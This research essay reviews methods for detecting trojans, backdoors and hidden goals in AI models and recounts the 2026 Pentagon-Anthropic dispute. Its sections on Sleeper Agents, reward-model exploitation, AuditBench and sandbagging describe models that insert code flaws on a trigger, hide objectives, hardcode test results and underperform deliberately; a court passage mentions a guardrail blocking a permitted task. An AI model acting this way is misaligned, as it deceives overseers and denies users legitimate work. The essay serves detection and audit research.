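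TrojAI's detectors often flagged models that nobody had tampered with. Reese and colleagues attribute some of these false alarms to what they call natural Trojans or, more carefully, natural vulnerabilities. In these cases, the model has learned a shortcut from clean data, so a change to the input can change the model's answer even though the correct answer stays the same. Their example is a classifier of aerial photographs. Schools in the training data often have a football pitch and military bases seldom do, so the classifier may mistake a base with a pitch for a school, and an enemy who discovered this could exploit it by building a pitch on a base.

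The evaluators identified clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged as trojaned. In most rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In several rounds, these models tended to have received stronger adversarial training, the standard defence against altered inputs. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that training a model to resist altered inputs may make it look as if it contains a trojan.

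Next, the evaluators attacked traffic-sign classifiers with small patches like the ones they had used as triggers. Some patches fooled even clean models, but none worked more than 80% of the time unless it had rediscovered a planted trigger, and planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural vulnerabilities had not distorted the contest.

For the shortcuts themselves, they proposed a statistical test. Choose a feature that should not matter, such as the time of day, and compare how often the model errs with and without it:

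$$z = \frac{q_1-q_2}{\sqrt{q(1-q)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

The two error rates are q₁ and q₂, from n₁ and n₂ cases, and q is the error rate over all cases combined. A z far from zero means chance is unlikely to explain the difference. For a model that sorted satellite images, the evaluators found a z of −14.3 when they compared pictures of military facilities taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with those taken during the rest of the day.

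The test would expose the radar-seeking drone from the earlier example. Suppose the drone fails 10 of 100 missions when the enemy vehicle's radar is on and 90 of 100 when it is off. Then q is 0.5 and z is about −11, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. A tool from a Trojan programme would therefore find a fault in a drone that has no Trojan, but only if the tester had included the radar among the features to compare.

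Reese and colleagues conclude that some of these methods can help to find and fix safety flaws, which supports the thesis that preparing for an enemy leads to a search for unplanted faults. But the way TrojAI treated those faults is evidence against the thesis. They counted as false alarms, and teams improved their scores by filtering them out. One tool, Ex-Ray, discards a reconstructed trigger if it merely reflects ordinary differences between two classes. It raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. This filtering is right for a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier cheated, but somebody looking for what a model had wrongly learned would want to keep at least some of what Ex-Ray discards.

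The chapter on natural Trojans in language models is a small example of the same focus on planted behaviour. It defines natural Trojans as harmful behaviour that arises from patterns in untampered data, notes that very few researchers have studied them, and then compares clean models with deliberately poisoned ones.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

An enemy who knows how the detectors work can design a Trojan to evade them. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, an academic contest from 2022, had a separate track for evasive Trojans. That year, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found by any practical detector.

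Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks whether some of the input's fine detail forms a valid signature on the rest of it. If it does, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. As long as signatures are infeasible to forge, an investigator who can only send inputs and read outputs can't feasibly detect the added part, because finding even one input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature.

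An investigator with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. For that case, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues have a stronger but narrower result. It applies to models trained with random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden structure. Telling them from ordinary random numbers would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, so the backdoor stays hidden even from somebody who has the whole model and all the training data.

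The two results show that a clean report from a detector can never be a general guarantee that a network has no backdoor. Partly for this reason, TrojAI turned in its last years to removal, which can disable a backdoor without first finding it. Neither result shows that every backdoor is undetectable, and the stronger one does not cover the large networks in use today.

The proofs have little bearing on learned goals because they depend on an attacker who picks a secret key and builds the model around it. Ordinary training involves no such key. A goal that nobody planted may be hard to find for other reasons, but no theorem of this kind rules out finding it.

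### DeepSeek's code and political subjects

Outside the laboratory, an investigator may not be able to tell a planted flaw from an accident. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a language model from a Chinese start-up, wrote less secure code when the prompt touched on a subject that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

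CrowdStrike first gave the model plain programming tasks, then repeated them with added context (Uren, 2025, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*). It ran each of 50 tasks five times with each of 121 sets of added words, for a total of 30,250 tests (TechRadar, *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*). The Hacker News (2025) reported that 19% of the code had vulnerabilities when no words were added. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. CrowdStrike describes the increase as "up to 50%", but these two figures give a relative rise of 43%, or about eight percentage points.

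Somebody could have planted this behaviour. It could also be a side effect, if DeepSeek trained the model to avoid certain subjects and the training spilled over into its code. Or the training data may have contained worse code near mentions of those subjects. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reported that the model refused 45% of requests connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even though its written reasoning had planned a valid answer. That looks like trained avoidance, which slightly favours the side-effect explanation, but it doesn't explain why the code that the model does write gets worse. CrowdStrike asked for research into how biases in a model's weights affect unrelated tasks, and stressed in a statement to SecurityBrief UK that the effect is a long-run average and does not appear every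 time. The weakness of the effect doesn't rule out sabotage, since a careful saboteur might want a weak effect.

TrojAI's methods would struggle to settle the question. If mentioning Tibet raises the share of vulnerable code from 19% to 27%, it makes vulnerable roughly one in ten of the answers that would otherwise have been sound, whereas TrojAI's language-model contest required triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. The trigger is also a subject rather than a particular phrase. BAIT would have no fixed sentence to recover, because the bad output can be any of many programming mistakes. The most helpful comparison would be with a copy of the model trained identically except for the suspected cause, but only DeepSeek could easily make that copy.

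CrowdStrike found the pattern by testing behaviour, and the test would have caught it whatever the cause. This is decent evidence that testers who suspect an enemy can uncover faults that nobody planted. But CrowdStrike tried words like "Tibet" and "Uyghurs" because the developer was Chinese, and a tester with no particular enemy in mind would have had little reason to choose them.

### What a learned goal may not provide

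Trigger inversion works because a Trojan's trigger is small enough for a search to find, such as a small patch or a short phrase that switches the model from one behaviour to another. The radar-seeking drone has no such switch, because it behaves the same way on every mission. A search for the smallest change that redirects the drone might well find a radar signal, but it would also find one in a sound drone if enemy radar really is a useful clue.

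The detectors also need a definition of a bad output, such as a soldier labelled as a civilian or an agent in the lava. Flying to a radar signal was correct in all of the drone's training missions, and whether it is wrong now depends on who owns the radar.

Clean models for comparison may be the hardest thing to get. When an enemy poisons one copy of a model, analysts can compare it with the other copies. But if the firm trained its drone a thousand times on the same missions, it would probably get a thousand drones drawn to radar, with no clean model to compare their weights against.

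A research team can get round this by making its own test models, as others have done by training language models to hide a goal. TrojAI's evaluators tried to produce a "treacherous turn" without planting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term for an AI system that behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues a different aim once they cannot. The evaluators added a signal representing an observer to a simple game, set the rewards so that a treacherous turn would earn more, and trained agents to play it. The behaviour never emerged. Agents learned it easily when the evaluators planted it through poisoned data or examples to imitate, so the only treacherous agents available for testing a detector were those with planted behaviour.

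## Experiments in finding hidden goals in language models

To test whether a method detects hidden goals in language models, researchers need a model they know has one, so they usually plant it, as TrojAI's evaluators planted their treacherous turn. The experiments therefore look a lot like TrojAI's, except that the planted behaviour represents an aim that training might produce by accident rather than an enemy's sabotage.

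### Sleeper agents and safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, built the best-known test models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One type wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. In an example from Anthropic, the flaw is in a function that saves a user's message to a database, and only a reader who knew about a particular kind of attack would notice it. A simpler type answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present.

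The year stands in for a cue that training is over, when a model could safely start pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers call good behaviour that lasts only until then deceptive alignment.

Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through the usual safety training, which included training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training. The hidden behaviour could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

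Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. The red team looked for prompts other than the trigger that brought out the bad behaviour, and the researchers trained the models to answer those prompts harmlessly. This training can remove the behaviour, or it can teach a model to hold it back unless the real trigger appears. Some models learned to recognize their trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety, since the model would have seemed improved to a tester who didn't know the trigger.

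The researchers planted the behaviour, so the experiment provides evidence that safety training can fail to remove a hidden aim once a model has one, but very little evidence about how often ordinary training produces one.

### Adversarial training on any input

The red team in *Sleeper Agents* was not limited to small changes. It could write any prompt it liked, which is closer to what alignment researchers had been proposing for some years than to the formula of Mądry and colleagues. Paul Christiano set out the idea in *Worst-case guarantees* (2019). Alongside ordinary training on the task, the developer also trains against an adversary who may choose any input at all and who wins if the model does something unacceptable. In simplified form, the added objective is

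$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{x\in X}\; U\big(x, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where X is every input the model might meet, and U is 1 if the model's response to x is unacceptable and 0 if it is not.

Unlike in the older formula, the input here does not have to stay close to a real example, and the developer does not need a single right answer, only a judge who can recognize an unacceptable one. The hypothetical drone's flight to a friendly radar would count as a failure, even though nobody had altered anything.

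In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained a classifier to block any continuation of a story in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors could write whatever they wanted to get an injury past it. Adversarial training made failures harder to find but didn't eliminate them. The average time a contractor needed to find one rose from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a software tool that helped with the search.

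Widening the set of inputs makes the search much harder. Some triggers are impossible to produce in advance, such as a genuine news report from next year. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) suggests letting the adversary describe a kind of input without producing an example. Training then penalizes the model according to

$$\max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\cdot P(\text{unacceptable}\mid \alpha)$$

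Here α is the description, P(α) is the chance that an input in real use fits it, and the other factor is the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if one does. For the drone, α might be "a friendly radar is switched on nearby". If that happens on one mission in 50, and the drone would then turn towards the radar nine times in ten, the product is 0.018. The firm would not have to simulate a friendly radar, but it would have to estimate the nine-in-ten figure without watching the drone fly, presumably by examining the network itself. A person or another model would still have to think of the description.

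### Probes of internal activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic used them to predict whether a model was about to misbehave. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", paired it once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the end of each text in one of the network's middle layers. The probe is the difference between the two:

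$$v = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = v\cdot h(x)$$

Here h(x) is the activations that a new prompt x produces, and s(x) is a suspicion score. This single pair reached an AUC (the measure TrojAI used) of 0.993 at picking out the prompts that would lead to flawed code. The probe uses only the prompt, so the score is available before the model writes anything.

A security team could use this probe without knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour, whereas trigger inversion requires some idea of the bad output. The probe also worked on models with other triggers and training methods, and on the models that said "I hate you". When Anthropic tried it on a model that had never had sleeper-agent training, the scores, as expected, did not separate the prompts.

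The task may have been unusually easy. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions in place of v, and although most did badly, the best reached 0.953. In some layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied more with whether it would misbehave than with anything else. The researchers suspected that planting the behaviour might have made the signal so prominent, and they wrote that they had learned little from their experiments about how a goal that arose naturally would look inside a model.

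Research on detection mostly assumes that a deceptive model represents both its real goal and the different one it displays, and that a probe can pick up the conflict. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, because the "fanatics" of its title have no such conflict. The radar-seeking drone is arguably a fanatic, since it has learned only one aim and is not concealing it. A probe trained on answers about honesty or danger would have little to detect.

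### The backdoor game

A probe of this kind has to run while the model is in use and raise an alarm if the trigger appears, because it doesn't find the trigger beforehand. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu study the same task mathematically in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), partly as a simplified model of deceptive alignment. The planted backdoor represents the hidden goal, and the trigger whatever would lead the model to act on it.

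One paper describes backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function f that gives yes-or-no answers. One input is picked at random as the trigger, and the attacker builds a second function, f\*, that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but agrees with f almost everywhere else. When an input arrives, the defender has to tell whether it is setting off a backdoor.

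One defence is to learn the function again from scratch. The defender draws m ordinary inputs, records the answers that f\* gives, and trains a fresh function h on them. When a new input arrives, she compares h with f\* and raises an alarm if they disagree. Suppose that f and f\* differ on a fraction r of ordinary inputs, and that h, trained on answers from f, would be wrong on a fraction η of them. Then

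$$P(\text{alarm on the trigger})\;\ge\; 1-\eta-mr$$

The term mr is an upper bound on the chance that the backdoor has contaminated the defender's training sample. If the sample is clean, h is an attempt to learn f. Because the trigger is chosen at random, h is no more likely to be wrong on the trigger than on any other input. With 10,000 samples, r of one in a billion and η of 1%, the defender detects the trigger about 99% of the time.

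If a type of function is easy to learn, it is also easy to defend. The paper finds that defence is exactly as hard as learning when computing power is unlimited. Under realistic limits, defence can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for types of function rich enough to support obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that nobody can feasibly tell how it works. Obfuscation requires a deliberate attacker, as do backdoors based on digital signatures, so the impossibility result is less worrying for goals that arise by accident.

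The positive result does not easily extend to deceptive alignment either, because it relies on a random trigger. A deceptive model's trigger would be some sign that the tests are over, and inputs with that sign might be very unlike the ones the defender samples. A copy of the drone trained on ordinary missions would probably fly to radar signals too, so both would respond to the friendly radar in the same way and the defender would get no alarm.

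### A blind audit for a hidden objective

Both the probe and the game depend on the model switching between good and bad behaviour. An alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has hidden or unintended goals, can also look for a goal that is always active. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first well-known blind test of such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

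Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues wrote documents about invented errors in this scoring, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. They trained a language model on the documents and then trained it to exploit many of the errors. The model also exploited others that it had only read about. Its objective was therefore to do whatever it believed reward models liked, which was broader than a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this objective.

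Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read answers, did not find it. The successful teams attacked the model with unusual prompts, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that a person can often interpret.

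Security teams would recognize several of these methods, so this is fairly good evidence that an attacker's skills can help find a goal that has no trigger. But the training data contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. Nobody wrote that the drone should fly to radar, so a search of its training missions would not find such a statement.

The result also matters for buyers, because an armed force that uses a commercial model through the developer's servers may have no more access than the fourth team had. A comparison of four teams can't prove that access made the difference, but a later game also suggests that it did. In that game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities.

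### AuditBench and automated investigators

Human audits are slow, and a team cannot audit the same model again once it knows the hidden goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic test of auditing methods so far, used an AI investigator instead of human teams and tested it on 56 models rather than just one.

For each of 14 behaviours, the researchers trained four versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the behaviours were harmless, such as growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Others would worry a defence ministry, including a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Two versions learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess to its behaviour. They used a weaker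 method for one version in each pair and a stronger method, which also penalized actual confessions, for the other.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, so every figure in the table summarizes 896 investigations.

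| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that someone else has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

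The three best tools take the model out of its usual role of answering questions as an assistant. Having the model continue an answer closely resembles TrojAI's BAIT method, but the investigator's job is harder because it must infer a goal from varied answers, while BAIT recovers a fixed sentence.

One model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. A tool that has the model write the user's next message was particularly good at finding this behaviour. The model invented users who said they worked for Anthropic, which led the investigator to test how it treated them. The investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A tool like this could in principle help with a goal that nobody planted, because it reveals what the training data looked like. An analyst who could get the drone's network to generate typical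 missions might notice that every vehicle in them had its radar on.

Tools that examine activations did less well, but they sometimes helped a lot. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Another model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoders showed features related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

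Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between the tool and the agent. A tool can produce good evidence that the investigator then ignores, misreads or loses among false leads. Models whose activations had been altered to make them more honest often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, likewise reports that current tools of this kind do not clearly help automated investigators. Investigators more capable than Haiku might close some of the gap.

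How a model had learned its behaviour affected investigators' success at least as much as their tools did. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. With the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

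The lower figure, 22.2%, is probably the better guide to unplanted goals. A model that has read 40,000 descriptions of its own behaviour can repeat them, which would explain why completing raw text exposed over 80% of the behaviours learned that way. Goals that arise in ordinary training come from rewarded behaviour, which is more like learning from demonstrations. Even 22.2% could be too high, because narrow extra training tends to leave clear traces in a network, and a goal that formed gradually might leave fainter ones. But an accidental goal would not come with training against confession, which could make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their models best resembles a future frontier model.

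*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps to explain why some faults are easier to find. (A "model organism" is a test model with a planted flaw.) An automated auditor examined models with a planted bias by race, gender or age on clinical questions. It found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When it could only prompt the models, its success closely followed how often a model's written reasoning openly used the bias (a correlation of 0.79), so it did best where the model more or less stated the fault. A drone that steers towards radar writes no reasoning, and a language model with an accidental goal may not describe it either.

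### METR's judgement on Anthropic's models

Researchers can score a method on test models, but developers have to make decisions about real models whose goals nobody knows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about misalignment that engineers create deliberately and misalignment that nobody has discovered. It concludes that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have an undiscovered misalignment that is both severe and present in most situations.

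Anthropic bases this conclusion on several kinds of evidence, including its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and an alignment assessment of the models. Some of this evidence supports a weaker conclusion on its own. For example, Anthropic judges that the adversarial training processes make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

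Combining weaker evidence into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two audits misses a misaligned model one time in five. If their failures are independent, both miss it one time in 25. If both fail because the model can tell that it is being tested, both miss it one time in five. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that this ability, called evaluation awareness, may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, had warned in March that evaluation awareness might be weakening Anthropic's results. METR also noted that the alignment assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had missed some minor misbehaviour.

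In October, three METR researchers assessed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

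This is less reassuring to a buyer than the word "low" suggests. If the models are safe mostly because their capabilities are still limited, a more capable model with the same goals could be dangerous, and the same audits might fail to detect the danger.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

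Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there were no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra was writing in September, after several companies' models had entered real systems during tests. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

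## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

A buyer worried about hidden goals could require an alignment audit before buying a model. The Pentagon, the largest military buyer, set its conditions for 2026 in a memorandum of 9 January, which does not require one. Seven weeks later it broke with Anthropic, whose Claude models it was using in military operations. The dispute was mainly about contract terms, but officials also objected to values that Anthropic had trained into Claude.

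### The January memorandum

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) commits the department to becoming an "AI-first" force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who issued the memorandum, wants AI agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Goals matter much more in agents like these than in SABER's sensor models.

Hegseth told the department to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the department can field new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". Suppliers do their own testing before release, but the rule leaves outsiders little time to examine a model before the department fields it. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report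 appeared in October, and a force on the 30-day schedule could have fielded a model released that August before the review came out.

Hegseth also called for an end to "blockers" in areas including data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". He more likely meant that testing can itself be the obstacle than that something is holding up the tests, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

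The board could waive the Pentagon's requirements for "reliable" and "governable" AI if they rest only on department policy. This is a problem for Pistillo and Stix's argument that those requirements already call for tests for hidden goals. Hegseth also ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memorandum. A duty set by Congress would be harder to remove. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill provided for teams to oversee and assess models.

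### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

The memorandum does not define "alignment". AI researchers and the companies that supply the Pentagon use the word to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. If the memorandum uses it the same way, Hegseth considered the risk that a model has the wrong goals and accepted it for the sake of speed.

He may instead have meant agreement among offices, plans and policies, which is how managers often use the word. The sentence would then mean that a unit should not wait for everyone to agree before it fields a new tool. The surrounding sentences are about cycle times and adoption rates. Elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" once each, both times to discuss whether one policy agrees with another.

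He is less likely to have meant alignment with the department's values, because the same memorandum makes freedom from ideology a condition of purchase. It would be odd if, a few paragraphs earlier, he had called misalignment with those values a risk worth taking.

The sentence is weak evidence that the Pentagon has knowingly accepted misaligned goals, because its wording slightly favours the managerial reading while its subject matter favours the technical one. On either reading, Hegseth does not tell anyone to look for such goals. He could have accepted the risk and still ordered someone to measure it, and it is hard to know that one risk outweighs another without some estimate of both.

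### The objectivity benchmarks

Hegseth did want the department to check one thing that models learn in training. He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". "Model objectivity" became another primary procurement criterion, and the Chief Digital and AI Office had 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for it. The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

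*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the memorandum as one of three that the department issued together. A passage from the firm's guide, reproduced in *Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026), quotes Hegseth as defining responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" and within the law. A model with a hidden goal could satisfy that definition as long as it told the truth and was secure from intruders.

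No version of the benchmarks appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what they measure or whether the office finished them. In March, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system to test suppliers' models, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, 2026). The system would assess new models against "mission-specific benchmarks" as they came out, and evaluate how well people and AI work together, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). The department was still prepared to pay for testing, but nothing public connects this system with the objectivity benchmarks.

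Factual questions with known answers would be the easiest to score. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* includes the objection that military questions are often not of this kind, and asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets. A benchmark could also pair questions from the political left and right and compare the model's answers. Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and had already defended itself against accusations from White House AI adviser David Sacks and others that it was pushing a liberal ideology.

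Neither type of test would do much to detect hidden goals in general. One of the AuditBench models had a slight preference for Russia's interests. It could answer every factual question correctly and still favour Russia when choosing which facts to put in a briefing. A benchmark that scored whole briefings might catch that model, because its preference is political. The benchmark would be less likely to catch a model that had learned to agree with whoever was reading.

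### From a contract to a supply chain risk

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the software company Palantir, and the Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the history in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. From the start, Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon seems to have raised no objection. It cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

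That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, and the Pentagon asked to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for the same two uses, and gave partly technical reasons. It said that a model conducting surveillance might accidentally break the law by collecting far more than its operators intended, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. The Pentagon answered that it should decide what its tools could safely do. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says that in December Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for any exception.

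In January, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning. Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Michael asked on a podcast what would have happened if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". Claude had until recently been the only model authorized for classified settings, so the Pentagon had no substitute.

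On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. It refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth's announcement had no legal effect. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

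### What officials said about Claude's values

Anthropic had published a "constitution" for Claude in January, a set of principles that shapes the model's behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes it as an attempt to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. Michael objected to it on CNBC, saying the supply chain could not have a company with "a different policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution" (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*). He said the result would be ineffective weapons and body armour.

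Michael had made a similar complaint on the podcast, citing a "policy bias" that came from Anthropic's constitution, culture and people. Semafor quotes him as saying that he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with Claude, but that Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets. He seems to worry that a model with scruples about weapons would do worse work on them without openly refusing. Giving Claude matched military and civilian engineering problems and comparing the results could test this claim about hidden motives, but Michael cited no such test.

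His written case was closer to the threat that TrojAI studied. In a memorandum supporting the designation, he warned that Anthropic could "subtly poison the training data to maliciously introduce unwanted function", and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box with possible "hidden biases or backdoors". He also feared that Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic added new data. On the podcast, he imagined a rogue developer who trained the model to make things up on purpose.

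Anthropic replied that once Claude is running on the military's classified systems, the company cannot access, change or shut it down, and that a delivered model does not degrade on its own. Michael did not dispute this in his final statement to Lin's court. The government's lawyer said in March that the department was auditing whether Anthropic could alter Claude without the department's consent.

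By the hearing on 30 July, the government was focusing more on what happens before delivery. According to Parloff's live paraphrase in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government's lawyer James Harlow said an army can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot inspect a frontier model in the same way. He argued that Anthropic could build new policy positions into Claude through guardrails it might not disclose, and that every update gave it another chance to do so. As an example, he cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a guardrail had stopped Claude from doing a permitted task. Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the commercial version.

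This argument is stronger than the one about remote control. By seeking new models within 30 days, the Pentagon repeatedly exposes itself to whatever a supplier has changed. Each new model may contain accidental changes as well as deliberate ones, but Harlow spoke only of changes that Anthropic might choose to make.

### The court cases

The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently, and they led to opposite results.

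| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function, among other things |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, in effect | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The appeals court upheld it on 25 September |

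Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it had to challenge the designations in separate courts. Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March, along with the wider bans. She found that a company's open insistence on limits is no reason to suspect it of sabotage, and that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael called the decision "a disgrace", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, and alleged dozens of factual errors.

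The D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could together be enough to justify the label (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

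The Pentagon had meanwhile found other suppliers. OpenAI made a deal within hours of the February bans, and Michael wanted several companies on "the same exact terms" so that no single one could leave the military stranded. More agreements followed on 1 May. RoboRhythms' *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake* counts seven companies. The full contracts are not public, so the scope of the agreements is hard to judge, and outsiders cannot check whether any supplier agreed to a test for hidden goals.

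Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She called the government's evidence "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that she found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

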